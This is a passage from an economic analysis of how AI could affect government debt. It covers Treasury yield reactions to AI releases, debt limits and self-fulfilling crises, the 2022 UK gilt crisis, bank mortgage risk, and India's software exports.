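In the simplest model, real yields fall because people expect consumption to grow more slowly or think an extreme outcome has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall, the average AI release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points, which would cancel most of rich countries' normal growth. Alternatively, each release would have to reduce the annual chance of human extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. It would also be strange for investors to become so much gloomier about growth whenever forecasters became more optimistic about AI.

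Maresca's theory avoids that problem, because the economy can grow faster even while buyers of safe bonds expect to lose income. In a more optimistic model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, AI makes wealthy shareholders richer. Wealthy people save a larger share of their income, so more money flows into safe assets and lowers their yields.

If AI releases made shareholders richer, share prices should have risen around those dates. But Andrews and Farboodi find that the S&P 500 and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved around releases much as they did around random dates. This counts somewhat against both theories. The test is weak, however, because Nvidia's shares rose so much over the period that even random dates show large gains, and because OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded.

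Caballero's theory is good news for a government that borrows, at least until it has to tax shareholders. If Maresca is right, however, yields fall because workers expect to earn less. Lower earnings would also reduce tax revenue, so the government would need to borrow more, though at lower rates.

### Is AI making US debt safer?

Yields could also fall because AI improves the government's finances. The economists Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue for this explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026). How much the government can repay depends on its future primary surpluses, so anything that raises them makes its bonds more valuable.

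The CBO's rules of thumb suggest that faster growth would considerably improve the federal budget balance. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, federal revenue would fall by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, mainly on pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. Lustig, Kung and Paron apply the same reasoning to faster growth over 30 years.

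| Extra productivity growth per year | Gain in the value of US debt | Gain if interest rates don't rise with growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $1.3 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 0.5 points | $6.5 trillion | $13.3 trillion |

With half a percentage point of extra growth, debt reaches about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. That is close to what Dynan and colleagues found with a similar boost to productivity. In both cases, the main reason is that spending grows more slowly than the economy.

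The valuation is rough. Kung and Paron's joint post with Lustig gives two figures, 70 and 101 basis points, for how much yields would fall if markets fully priced in 0.1 points of extra growth. The lower figure fits the rest of their calculation better. A gain of $1.3 trillion is about 4% of the debt's $32.1 trillion market value, and since Treasuries have roughly six years left to run on average, a 4% rise in price corresponds to a fall in yield of about 70 basis points.

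The post also gives two values, 1.07% and 1.53%, for how much revenue rises when GDP rises by 1%. The projections by Dynan and colleagues favor the lower value, since very little of the debt reduction they project comes from revenue growing faster than GDP.

In one respect, the fiscal theory fits the event studies better than a fall in expected consumption does. If an extra 0.1 points of annual growth lowers yields by 70 basis points, a 10-basis-point decline requires investors to expect only about 0.014 points more growth a year. Thirty such releases would add 0.4 points, well within the range of economists' forecasts. But by the same arithmetic, half a point of extra growth would lower yields by around three percentage points. That is hard to believe, because a 10-year Treasury would then yield about 2% in an economy growing faster than today's.

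One reason for this extreme sensitivity is that the US government is not expected to run surpluses for decades. Lustig, Kung and Paron value its primary balances over the next 30 years at minus $12.5 trillion. To match the actual price of the debt, they have to assume surpluses after 2055 are worth $44.6 trillion today. Bondholders are therefore already counting on an unannounced tax increase, spending cut or other correction.

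There is independent evidence that investors respond to budget news. *Can U.S. Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?* (Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig, 2024) studied the days when the CBO published cost estimates for proposed laws. Estimates showing large added deficits lowered the value of outstanding Treasuries by more than 20% in total between 1997 and 2022.

Evidence that this happens around AI releases is weaker. If US debt became safer, the price of insuring it against default should fall, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in credit default swaps, the contracts that provide this insurance. Treasuries should also gain more than company bonds, but the gap between their yields did not widen around good-news releases. Neither test is decisive, because a heavily indebted United States is more likely to let inflation erode its debt than to default outright, and good AI news can make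 companies look safer too. But yields on inflation-protected Treasuries also fell, so less fear of inflation can't fully explain the drop in yields.

The larger problem for this report is that the valuation assumes the tax system will keep working much as it does now. Individual income taxes supplied 52% of federal revenue in the first part of fiscal year 2026, and corporate taxes only about 6%, according to Fortune. If AI moves income from salaries to profits, revenue will grow more slowly than the CBO's rules imply. Lustig, Kung and Paron warn of a different risk, that Congress will give the extra revenue away. They point to the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which helped use up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

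### The rise in yields in 2026

The 30-year Treasury yield rose from a close of 4.63% on February 27, 2026, to a peak of 5.66% on October 5, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). By November 25, after falling for eight trading days in a row, it was down to 5.23%, still 0.4 percentage points higher than at the start of the year.

The 10-year yield followed a similar course. It reached about 5.3% during the autumn, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.92%* (2026). The Treasury's official figure for November 3 was 4.95% (EconoTimes, *U.S. Treasury Yields Ease as 10-Year Rate Stands at 4.9167%*, 2026). In early December, the yield jumped 13 basis points in a day to 5.06% (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%*, 2026).

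The war with Iran raised oil prices and inflation, and investors began to expect higher short-term interest rates from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. PIMCO calculates that the 10-year yield rose by 51 basis points in the three months after February 27, the last business day before the war. Expectations of higher short-term rates accounted for 38 of those basis points, and a higher term premium for only 13.

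A large increase in bond supply raises yields mainly through the term premium, the extra return investors want for the risk of holding long-term debt. On PIMCO's figures, extra borrowing by AI companies and the government together could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the rise up to late May. AI may have had a further effect through the Federal Reserve, since building data centers adds to demand and inflation. Yields continued to rise until October, so the spring figures may not describe the rest of the year.

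Faster expected growth is another possible cause. The economist Nouriel Roubini attributes much of the rise in American yields to stronger private demand for credit and to higher potential growth from the technology industry's investment. If he is right, the rise is less of a threat to American debt, because g rises along with r. Roubini worries more about higher yields in advanced economies that are stagnating and innovating less. Investors can move money between countries, so an American AI boom can raise borrowing costs in Italy or Japan long before it raises growth there.

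Even so, the rise is far smaller than Chow and colleagues would expect before explosive economic growth. If σ is 1 and uncertainty doesn't change, a rise of one percentage point in real yields would correspond to one extra point of growth. In March 2026, before most of the rise, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Part of the increase since then reflects inflation, so real yields have risen less than nominal yields.

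### AI borrowing or government deficits?

AI companies used to pay for most of their investment out of profits, but they now borrow heavily. Meta, Oracle and other technology companies borrowed $250 billion worldwide in roughly the first five months of 2026, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Thomas Urano of the investment firm Sage Advisory puts their capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and expects it to approach $1 trillion in 2027. He compares this spending to a federal stimulus package (Kitco, 2026).

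The market strategist Ed Yardeni thinks this borrowing is pushing up Treasury yields. Companies with good credit ratings sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds in the United States from January to July, 27% more than a year earlier. A borrower that sells so many bonds ordinarily has to offer a much higher yield than the government does, but demand for AI companies' bonds has been so strong that this gap, or spread, has barely widened. Yardeni concludes that Treasury yields have risen instead, because money that goes into company bonds is no longer available to the government (Ma, 2026, *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd...*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called some AI borrowers "almost yield-agnostic," meaning that they expect such high profits that they hardly care what they pay.

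*How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes less visible ways in which AI finance can raise long-term rates. Private lenders often charge AI projects a variable rate. When the parties use financial contracts to swap it for a fixed rate, somebody else has to take on the long-term interest rate risk, just as if the company had sold a long bond. AI borrowers may also crowd out banks and other financial companies that want to sell bonds.

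MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) gives a reason to expect AI debt to have a smaller effect on Treasury yields. AI bonds compete most directly with Treasuries when investors see the two as almost equally safe. But spreads on many AI bonds have been rising since borrowing sped up in the fall of 2025. As these bonds become riskier, investors who want safety are less likely to buy them instead of Treasuries.

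Robin Brooks of the Brookings Institution blames the federal deficit for higher yields. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026), he compares how much each part of the American economy saves and invests. During the internet boom around 2000, companies outside finance went from net savers to net borrowers. For a few years, their borrowing was as large as the country's entire current account deficit, the amount by which its payments abroad exceed its receipts. But in the first quarter of 2026, those companies as a group were still saving more than they invested, while the government was absorbing the savings of others.

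Brooks's data show that government borrowing is much larger than net corporate borrowing. But they don't fully explain why yields rose, because that depends on changes in borrowing and saving rather than their levels. As a hypothetical example, if companies cut their net lending to the rest of the economy from $500 billion a year to $200 billion, savings would become scarcer even though the companies were still net savers. The data also end in March, before most of the rise in yields.

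The federal deficit was already very large before 2026, and it grew by about $200 billion in fiscal year 2026. Yardeni's figures imply that companies sold around $360 billion more in bonds in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, though some of that money went to repay old bonds. Company borrowing may therefore have grown at least as much as government borrowing.

Deficits could still be the main cause if investors have become less willing to finance them. Brooks believes that investors are finally becoming less tolerant of high public debt. Lustig (2026) likewise argues in *America's Risky Debt* that investors now pay less extra for the safety of Treasuries and sell them on bad budget news. Christensen and Rudebusch are more cautious. They examined 52 pieces of fiscal news between 2020 and September 2025, including elections, budget votes and CBO estimates, and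 found that the days around them accounted for only about 20% of the rise in the neutral rate. Neither deficits nor AI has been shown to explain most of that earlier increase.

Under either explanation, the government's borrowing costs would rise in the same way, because it pays the market yield. If AI borrowing is responsible, yields could fall when the construction boom ends, but the end of the boom won't lower them if the cause is investors' doubt about the government's willingness to control its debt.

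### The Treasury's bond buybacks

In August 2026, the Treasury unexpectedly announced that it would buy back more of its long-term bonds. Yields fell briefly but soon rose again because investors doubted that the purchases could hold them down (Fortune, 2026).

In a buyback, the Treasury pays investors for an old bond before it matures. Since the government runs a deficit, it has to borrow the money, usually by selling shorter-term debt. Total debt hardly changes, but investors hold fewer long bonds, which should lower long-term yields a little. However, the Treasury must refinance sooner. If it replaces a $100 billion bond due in 2050 with one-year debt, it will have to sell another $100 billion of bonds next year at whatever yield investors then demand.

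Brooks saw the announcement as an attempt to cap yields artificially. The dollar fell sharply, and investors bought safe-haven assets in case the government eventually relied on inflation to reduce its debt. In early September, Brooks called the situation "all-hands-on-deck" (Ma, 2026, *U.S. debt is even worse than it seems*).

Lustig objects to official intervention because it hides information. Congress can use bond prices to judge how much more it can safely borrow, but not if the authorities step in whenever prices fall. He wants the Federal Reserve to stay out of the bond market except in narrowly defined circumstances. His warning also applies to AI. If investors began to worry about lost wage taxes, buybacks could keep early signs of that worry from showing up in long-term yields.

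### Are investors pricing in a loss of wage taxes?

None of this evidence can show whether investors fear that AI will reduce tax revenue. Bond yields reflect expectations about growth, inflation, central bank policy and public debt, and AI affects all of them. Yields could fall even if investors feared a serious loss of tax revenue, because worried workers and wealthy shareholders were buying bonds. They could also rise because of data centers and oil prices when nobody was thinking about tax revenue.

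The effect might also be too small to notice. Suppose investors became certain that the US labor share would fall by five points. In the earlier illustration, a fall of that size cost the government 0.75% of GDP a year, which would add about 7.5 points to the debt ratio over a decade. By the CBO's rule of thumb, long-term rates would rise by about 15 basis points. The 10-year yield moved by almost that much in one day in early December. Only a much larger loss, or a sudden collapse of confidence in the government, would stand out from ordinary market movements.

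The event studies also cover only US bonds. Good AI news can plausibly make the government of a country that sells AI look safer, but it could make the government of a country that imports AI look riskier. Comparing yields across countries that depend on wage taxes to different degrees would be a more direct test than studying only the United States.

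## How could a slow loss of revenue become a debt crisis?

A government can run a growing deficit for years as long as investors keep buying its bonds. A crisis begins when they stop buying or demand yields that the government can't afford. The government then can't borrow to repay its maturing bonds, so it must default, find emergency loans or have its central bank create the money. A gradual loss of wage taxes can bring the crisis closer, even without a single bad year, because it lowers the amount of debt that lenders think the government can carry.

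### The debt limit

In the debt equation, a primary surplus of r minus g times the debt ratio holds the ratio steady. The highest debt a government could service is therefore:

**debt limit = largest sustainable primary surplus ÷ (r − g)**

The figures in this table are illustrations.

| Largest sustainable surplus (% of GDP) | r − g | Debt limit (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 point | 300% |
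| 3% | 2 points | 150% |
| 2%, after the tax base shrinks | 2 points | 100% |

A government that owes 120% of GDP is below its limit in the first two rows and above it in the third, even though it has not borrowed more.

A permanent loss of revenue is much more dangerous than a temporary one. Losing 1% of GDP a year for three years adds about three percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP. Losing it forever lowers the debt limit by 50 points if the interest rate on the debt exceeds the growth rate by 2 points, and by 100 if it exceeds it by 1. Lenders may therefore tolerate a revenue gap if they expect the government to eventually tax AI profits, but panic over a gap of the same size if they don't.

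The formula gives no limit when growth exceeds the interest rate, as it still does in the United States. But interest rates tend to rise with debt. Suppose the interest rate equals the growth rate when debt is 100% of GDP, then rises by the CBO's 2 basis points for each extra point of debt. A government that can sustain a 3% surplus reaches its limit at about 182% of GDP. If it can sustain only 2%, the limit is about 162%. In this more realistic version, losing a point of surplus lowers the limit by 20 points instead of 50 or 100.

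### Why nobody knows where the limit is

The largest surplus a government can sustain depends on what voters will accept, which is hard to measure. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Fiscal Fatigue, Fiscal Space and Debt Sustainability in Advanced Economies*, studied how 23 countries adjusted their budgets as debt rose between 1970 and 2007. At moderate debt levels, governments improved their primary balance when debt increased. This response weakened once debt reached 90 to 100% of GDP and turned negative near 150%. Ghosh and colleagues call this fiscal fatigue, because each further tax rise or spending cut is harder than the last.

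Their debt limits mostly fall between 150% and 250% of GDP. The estimate for the United States ranges from 160% to 183%, depending on the interest rate. They couldn't calculate a limit for Japan because its debt was not on course to settle at any level. Yet Japan borrows without difficulty at about 204% of GDP. A related IMF paper, *Fiscal Space* (Ostry, Ghosh and colleagues, 2010), cautions that the limit is not an absolute barrier. The limit also leaves out the risk that lenders refuse to roll over debt, so a prudent government would stay well below it.

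In simulations by Ghosh and colleagues, yields stay low until debt is close to the limit and then rise abruptly. Low yields are therefore weak evidence that a government is safe.

*When Does Federal Debt Reach Unsustainable Levels?* (Smetters and He, 2026), a newer study from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, bases its limit for US federal debt on wages. It puts the limit at about 210% of GDP, beyond which no feasible new tax on labor income could cover the interest. Under current policy, the median projection reaches the limit between 2045 and 2051, depending on health care costs. Holding debt at the limit would require a permanent extra tax of about 15% on all wages. That is three times the rate from a simple calculation, because heavy debt raises interest rates and shrinks the economy, and people work less when taxes rise.

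If AI lowered the labor share from 60% to 55%, the new tax would have to be about 16.4% to raise the same share of GDP, even if nobody worked less in response. Congress could tax capital instead, which Smetters and He do not model. Their limit would then depend less on wages and more on the government's ability to collect tax from AI companies and their shareholders.

*Do Governments React to Public Debt Accumulation?* (2025) finds that governments in many advanced and emerging economies respond to rising debt by adjusting their budgets enough to remain solvent. The US Congress used to do so as well, but Auerbach and Yagan (2024) find that its behavior changed after 2003. They calculate that returning to its 1984–2003 habits would be more than enough to keep debt below 250% of GDP for the next century. However, 250% is above the Penn Wharton limit.

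### When fear of default causes a default

Investors can bring on a crisis before debt reaches the limit. The economist Guillermo Calvo showed in *Servicing the Public Debt* (1988) that whether a government can repay its debt can depend on what lenders expect. Lenders who expect default charge such high interest that the government can't pay, even though it could have paid at the low rates they charge when they expect repayment.

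Suppose a government borrows $100 billion for a year. It could repay up to $130 billion in a good year but only $108 billion in a bad one, and the chance of a bad year is 20%. Safe loans earn 4%, and lenders recover half of what they lent if the government defaults.

Lenders who are confident of repayment charge 4% on a $100 billion loan, so the government owes $104 billion, which it can pay even in a bad year. If lenders instead fear a default in a bad year, they need 17.5% to earn the same return on average. The government then owes $117.5 billion and does default if the year is bad, so the lenders' expectations prove correct in both cases.

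With these numbers, a panic can cause the default that investors fear only if the government borrows between about $92 billion and $104 billion. If it borrows less, it could pay even the panic rate in a bad year, and if it borrows more, it would default in a bad year even at 4%.

Now suppose AI erodes wage taxes, and the most the government can repay in a bad year falls from $108 billion to $100 billion. The danger zone moves down to between $85 billion and $96 billion. A government that borrows $90 billion was safe from panic before but is now exposed to it, and there may be no visible sign of the change.

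Ayres, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises with Long Stagnations*, tested whether this mechanism could matter in practice. They used growth data from countries such as Argentina and Spain, where long periods of growth and stagnation alternate. They found that expectations alone could cause a crisis during stagnation but almost never during high growth. In their simulations, Argentina goes from repeated defaults to hardly any when lenders become more optimistic and nothing else changes.

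The euro area offers some real-world evidence. In 2012, Italy and Spain were paying interest rates over five percentage points higher than the safest borrowers. The European Central Bank (ECB) then promised to buy the bonds of troubled members if necessary, and the gap fell below two points in most of the affected countries without any purchases. Calvo had suggested a ceiling on interest rates as one way to prevent the bad outcome, and the ECB's promise worked much like one. But economists disagree about how much of the crisis was panic. Ayres and colleagues cite a study by Bocola and Dovis in which expectations played only a minor role.

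Lenders can also refuse to lend, whatever the interest rate. In a model by the economists Cole and Kehoe, which Smetters and He summarize, a government with moderate debt can pay what it owes if investors keep refinancing it, but not if they all stop at once. Each investor then has a reason to stop lending before the others do, as in a bank run.

A crisis can also build up over years. *Slow Moving Debt Crises* (Lorenzoni and Werning, 2019) describes how fear of a distant default raises yields, higher interest adds to the debt, and the larger debt eventually justifies the fear. Lorenzoni and Werning (2015) used Italy as their example when presenting an earlier version. Italy's bond auctions kept working, but its debt grew faster despite efforts to control the budget. A revenue gap would fit this pattern well because it adds to the debt every year and gives investors time to worry.

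### Maturity sets the speed

The effect of a rise in yields depends on how soon the government has to refinance its debt. As an illustration, two governments each owe 100% of GDP and run deficits of 5% of GDP. One government's bonds mature evenly over ten years, and the other's over two and a half. In both countries, yields rise by three percentage points and the economy doesn't grow.

| | Ten-year spread | Two-and-a-half-year spread |
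|---|---|---|
| Gross financing need in the first year | 15% of GDP | 45% of GDP |
| Extra annual interest after one year of borrowing | 0.45% of GDP | 1.35% of GDP |
| Extra annual interest after three years | 1.35% of GDP | 3.45% of GDP |

The first government has several years to raise taxes or wait for AI profits. The second must borrow more from bond buyers in one year than a typical OECD government collects in tax, so no budget could make up the shortfall if buyers stopped buying.

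Lorenzoni and Werning find that low debt, a budget that tightens strongly as debt rises, and sufficiently long maturities all prevent slow-moving crises. But long bonds usually carry higher interest rates, and a treasury that shortens its maturities to save on interest becomes more vulnerable to a crisis.

### Governments that can print what they owe

A government that borrows in its own currency never has to run out of money to pay bondholders, because its central bank can create more. The Center for American Progress sees no risk that the United States will be unable to pay unless Congress refuses to raise the debt ceiling. Investors can still demand higher yields, because they may be repaid in money that buys less.

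Inflation reduces the real value of old bonds. If inflation runs five percentage points above what investors expected for three years, a fixed-rate bond loses about 14% of its real value. But investors will demand higher yields on new bonds, so a government that frequently refinances its debt gains little. Inflation also tends to weaken the currency, which makes imports more expensive.

The authorities can instead hold yields down, either by having the central bank buy government bonds or by making banks and pension funds hold them at low returns. Economists call this financial repression. Darvas and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Can Advanced Economies Avoid Debt Distress?*, warn that governments might try repression or surprise inflation and that both have significant drawbacks. Either way, savers bear much of the cost.

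If AI lowered prices across the economy, a central bank could create more money to buy bonds without causing high inflation. With inflation up in 2026, central banks have less room to do so.

A government that owes dollars can't print them, and a fall in its own currency raises the debt relative to its GDP. If it owes dollars worth 40% of GDP and its currency loses 30% of its value, the debt rises to about 57% of GDP before domestic prices adjust. High yields can do lasting damage even when the debt looks small. Argentina owed only 35% of GDP in 1993, but it paid about seven percentage points more than the United States on its dollar bonds for the rest of the decade. Ayres and colleagues estimate that the extra interest came to almost 2.5% of GDP a year. The government defaulted after a long recession.

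Euro area members borrow in the currency they use, but only the ECB can create it, so their safety in a panic depends on whether the ECB is willing to help.

### The British bond market in September 2022

Britain borrows in its own currency and has its own central bank, yet the market for its government bonds, called gilts, came close to collapse within days. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described how this happened in a letter to Parliament.

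| Date | Event | Change in long-term gilt yields |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | The Bank announces its interest rate decision | Up about 20 basis points |
| September 23 | The government announces its "mini-budget" of tax cuts | Up 30 |
| September 26 | Investment funds warn that they may have to sell gilts | Up about 50 |
| September 27 | Yields fall by 20 in the morning, then reverse | Up 67 from morning to evening |
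| September 28 | The Bank announces gilt purchases | Down more than 100 |

By September 28, the 30-year yield had risen by 130 basis points in three trading days, three times as much as in any other comparable period, according to *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023).

The mini-budget set off the rise in gilt yields, but pension investments made it much worse. Many British pension schemes invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed money to buy extra gilts. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a fund that owns £150 of gilts, bought with £30 of its own capital and £120 of debt. If yields rise by one percentage point, the price of a 20-year gilt falls by roughly 20%, and the fund loses about £30, which is all its capital.

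As prices fell, lenders demanded more collateral and the funds had to sell gilts to reduce their debts, which lowered prices further. On September 26, fund managers' warnings implied that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts in a short time, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. Most pension schemes had enough assets to rescue their funds, but they couldn't transfer the money quickly enough. Pinter and colleagues estimate that forced selling caused about half of the fall in gilt prices, and that fiscal policy probably caused the rest.

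The Bank of England bought gilts for 13 working days. On October 10 it doubled its maximum daily purchase to £10 billion, and a day later it began buying inflation-linked gilts as well. It spent £19.3 billion, far less than it had offered, and had sold all the gilts by January 12, 2023. In his second letter, Cunliffe notes that the government canceled its corporate tax cut on October 14 and reversed other measures three days later.

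Britain was in no danger of running out of pounds, but the crisis shows how quickly a change in investors' opinion can spread through institutions that have borrowed against government bonds. AI would erode tax revenue more slowly than the mini-budget did, but investors could still learn about the damage suddenly, for instance if an official forecaster cut its revenue projections for the next decade. The British government could withdraw the policy that had frightened investors, whereas a government that had lost its wage tax revenue would have to find new revenue or cut spending, which takes longer and is harder to promise convincingly.

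### Unemployed professionals, mortgages and banks

Job losses could also weaken banks. Lawyers, programmers and managers often have large mortgages because lenders regard their incomes as secure. If many of them lost their jobs at once and couldn't find work at similar pay, some would default. Forced sales would push down house prices in their cities, so banks would recover less from each default.

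Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, including $40 billion in mortgages, and $8 billion in capital to absorb losses. If a tenth of the mortgages default and the bank recovers 70% of the money, it loses $1.2 billion, or 15% of its capital. If a fifth default and it recovers only half, it loses $4 billion, or half its capital. The bank would probably cut lending well before it failed, so other businesses and their employees would lose income and the government would lose more tax revenue.

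Banks also own government bonds. If this bank holds $15 billion of bonds with about six years left to run, a two-percentage-point rise in yields could cost it another $1.8 billion. Worries about the government's finances can therefore weaken banks, which may then need government help. Ghosh and colleagues count possible bank rescues among the hidden liabilities that can leave a government much closer to its debt limit than it appears from official figures.

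A one-time rescue costing 5% of GDP is small compared with a debt of 100% of GDP, but the treasury has to borrow the money in the same year that it is losing wage taxes and paying more unemployment benefits. If it already needed to sell bonds worth 35% of GDP, it must now sell 40% or more to investors who have just become nervous.

So far, the mortgage step is hypothetical. As of September 2026, employers cited AI in 21% of announced US job cuts, and it was the most common reason given this year, according to *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026). But companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The finance professor Tania Babina saw no systematic evidence in June that AI was taking jobs, as Pizzolato (2026) reports in *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?*

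Banks' own risk estimates are fairly optimistic, at least for companies. Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026), in *Headwind or tailwind?*, found that banks in four large euro-area countries lowered their estimates of default risk by about 5% for businesses in industries highly exposed to AI, as attention to the technology grew after ChatGPT's release. This doesn't settle whether mortgages are also safer, because replacing staff with software can make an employer a safer borrower while making its former employees riskier ones.

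Banks could also lose money if AI disappoints, because they have lent enormous sums for data centers and other infrastructure, as Place (2026) describes in *AI might be in its bubble phase. How exposed are banks?* In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026), the economist Jason Furman argues that an AI bust probably wouldn't become a financial crisis like that of 2008, because the worst crises start with assets that everyone considers safe, and everyone is already nervous about AI lending. By that reasoning, professionals' mortgages deserve more attention than data center loans.

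Mortgage losses would be largest if AI replaced many workers, while infrastructure losses would be largest if demand for AI fell short. Both kinds of loss could occur together if AI worked well but competition pushed its price so low that data center owners couldn't repay their loans.

### Would expected AI growth calm lenders?

Faster growth raises the debt limit, often by more than lost revenue lowers it. In the earlier example, the government's limit fell from 150% to 100% of GDP when its largest sustainable surplus shrank from 3% to 2%. If AI adds one percentage point to growth and the interest rate stays the same, the gap between the interest rate and growth (r minus g) falls from 2 percentage points to 1. The limit then rises to 200% of GDP, above the original 150% despite the smaller tax base.

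But if the interest rate rises by as much as growth does, the limit stays at 100%. If a country gets the higher interest rates of a global AI boom but none of the growth, r minus g rises to 3 and the limit falls to about 67%.

A delay in tax revenue shouldn't by itself frighten lenders who are confident about the boom. They would expect the government to repay them later out of a larger economy, and would refinance its debt in the meantime. The results of Ayres and colleagues support this view, since they show that panics are rarely self-fulfilling when growth is high. But a country where AI destroys jobs before it raises output could resemble the stagnating economies where self-fulfilling panics do occur.

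A fall in AI share prices could also undermine confidence. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, has compared AI investment to the canal and railway manias of the 19th century and the dot-com boom, as Crosman (2026) reports in *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*. Smetters and He assume that today's asset prices are justified. If an AI bubble burst, government debt would grow relative to private wealth, and investors would demand a higher return to hold it.

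Even lenders who expect a boom may charge high yields if they think there is a small chance of disaster. Suppose they see a 90% chance that AI makes a government's debt easy to repay and a 10% chance that the government defaults and repays only 60% of what a safe loan would have paid. If safe one-year bonds yield 4%, lenders need about 8.6% on this government's bonds to expect the same return. A bigger boom wouldn't lower that figure, because bondholders receive only the agreed interest however rich the country becomes. Ghosh and colleagues show that greater uncertainty about the budget usually lowers the debt limit for this reason, even if good and bad surprises are equally likely. Investors who mainly want to profit from a boom can buy shares in AI companies instead.

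## What happens to the currencies of countries that export labor?

When AI replaces people who work for foreign customers or employers, their home country loses tax revenue and some of the foreign income it uses to pay for imports, so its currency may fall. The Indian rupee fell sharply in 2025 and 2026 while India's software exports were still growing. Expensive oil and departing investors explain the fall better than lost contracts do, although AI may have helped to draw those investors away.

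Countries export labor in two ways. Some people stay at home and sell services abroad, for example by writing software or answering customers' calls. Others move to another country and send part of their pay home as remittances. Both kinds of income count as receipts in the country's current account. AI threatens remote services sooner than remittances, because clients already buy these services over the internet and can switch to software without physical changes to their workplace. Many migrants do physical work, which software alone can't take over.

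### From lost contracts to a weaker currency

A hypothetical country with a GDP of $400 billion pays the rest of the world $100 billion a year and receives $92 billion, including $20 billion for software and call centers. The $8 billion difference, or 2% of GDP, is its current account deficit, which foreign investors and lenders have to finance. Outlook Business describes the same arrangement in India, where it works smoothly and keeps the rupee stable as long as investors remain confident in the country.

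If foreign clients replace a quarter of the services with AI, receipts fall by $5 billion and the deficit widens to 3.25% of GDP. Importers want as many dollars as before, but exporters have fewer to sell. The dollar therefore becomes more expensive in local currency, unless investors bring in more dollars or the central bank sells some of its reserves. Its price keeps rising until people import less, other industries export more, or local shares and bonds become cheap enough to attract foreign buyers.

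A weaker currency raises import prices. If a dollar costs 15% more and imports make up a fifth of what households buy, consumer prices rise by up to 3%. The central bank may raise interest rates to contain the inflation, and the government would then pay more interest on new bonds. The weaker currency also makes any debt the government owes in dollars harder to repay.

The direct loss of tax revenue can be smaller than the increase in interest costs. Suppose wages made up 60% of the lost $5 billion, and the government collected a quarter of those wages through taxes on income and spending. It would lose $750 million a year, or about 0.2% of GDP. If it owes 80% of GDP and yields rise by one percentage point, its annual interest bill eventually grows by 0.8% of GDP, four times the lost tax revenue.

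Depreciation also offsets some of the losses. The remaining exporters get more local currency for each dollar they earn, so they may report higher profits and pay more tax. Taxes on imports can bring in more local currency too. The country's clothes, machinery and hotels become cheaper for foreigners, and some industries hire people who lost their jobs in others.

Software companies can also lower their dollar prices, but that may not keep them in business. An Indian programmer earning 2 million rupees a year cost about $23,400 at the exchange rate of March 2025 and about $21,500 at the rate of early December 2026. That discount could win a contract from a programmer in Poland, but it would make little difference against an AI system that did the same job for a tenth of the price. Depreciation therefore helps the trade balance mostly through industries that AI isn't replacing.

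### India's software exports

India exported $221.4 billion of software services in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, 8.2% more than the year before. *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 billion in 2025-26* (Business Standard, 2026) reports these figures from a survey by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The exports equaled about 6% of India's GDP. The United States bought 54.1% of them and Europe 31.8%, so if American companies decided to use AI instead, it would quickly affect India's foreign income.

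Indian companies' foreign subsidiaries sold another $17.9 billion of software locally, up from $13.9 billion. These sales grew much faster than exports from India, but they help the rupee less because the subsidiaries pay many of their workers abroad.

More recent payments data also show no collapse. The table uses RBI figures from Prokerala's *India's CAD dips to 2 per cent of GDP in July-September quarter* (2026).

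| India's external payments ($ billion) | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods trade | −89.0 | −88.6 |
| Services, net | +50.9 | +53.9 |
| Remittances received | +38.2 | +39.3 |
| Investment income and similar payments, net | −17.0 | −21.7 |
| Current account balance | −18.8 | −19.2 |

(The table omits some smaller transfers, so the rows don't add up exactly to the balance.)

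Services and remittances brought in $93.2 billion in the latest quarter, enough to cover the whole deficit in goods. The current account was in deficit mainly because foreign investors earned more in India than Indians earned abroad. The RBI also reported that computer services exports had grown over the year.

Export growth doesn't prove that AI has had no effect. Exports might have grown faster without it, and clients may wait for a contract to expire before they replace a supplier. Net services income grew 5.9% from a year earlier, more slowly than the 8.2% growth in software exports, but the two measures cover different industries and periods. A serious loss of contracts should eventually reduce dollar receipts, which haven't fallen.

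V. Anantha Nageswaran, the Indian government's chief economic adviser, thinks people underestimate how far the industry has moved beyond routine work. India has about 1,800 global capability centers, offices where multinationals employ Indian staff directly. In Business Today's *India's currency rate not justified by its fundamentals* (2026), he contrasts a center that designs chips or models risk for a bank with a call center that handles insurance claims, and argues that AI can't replace the two equally well.

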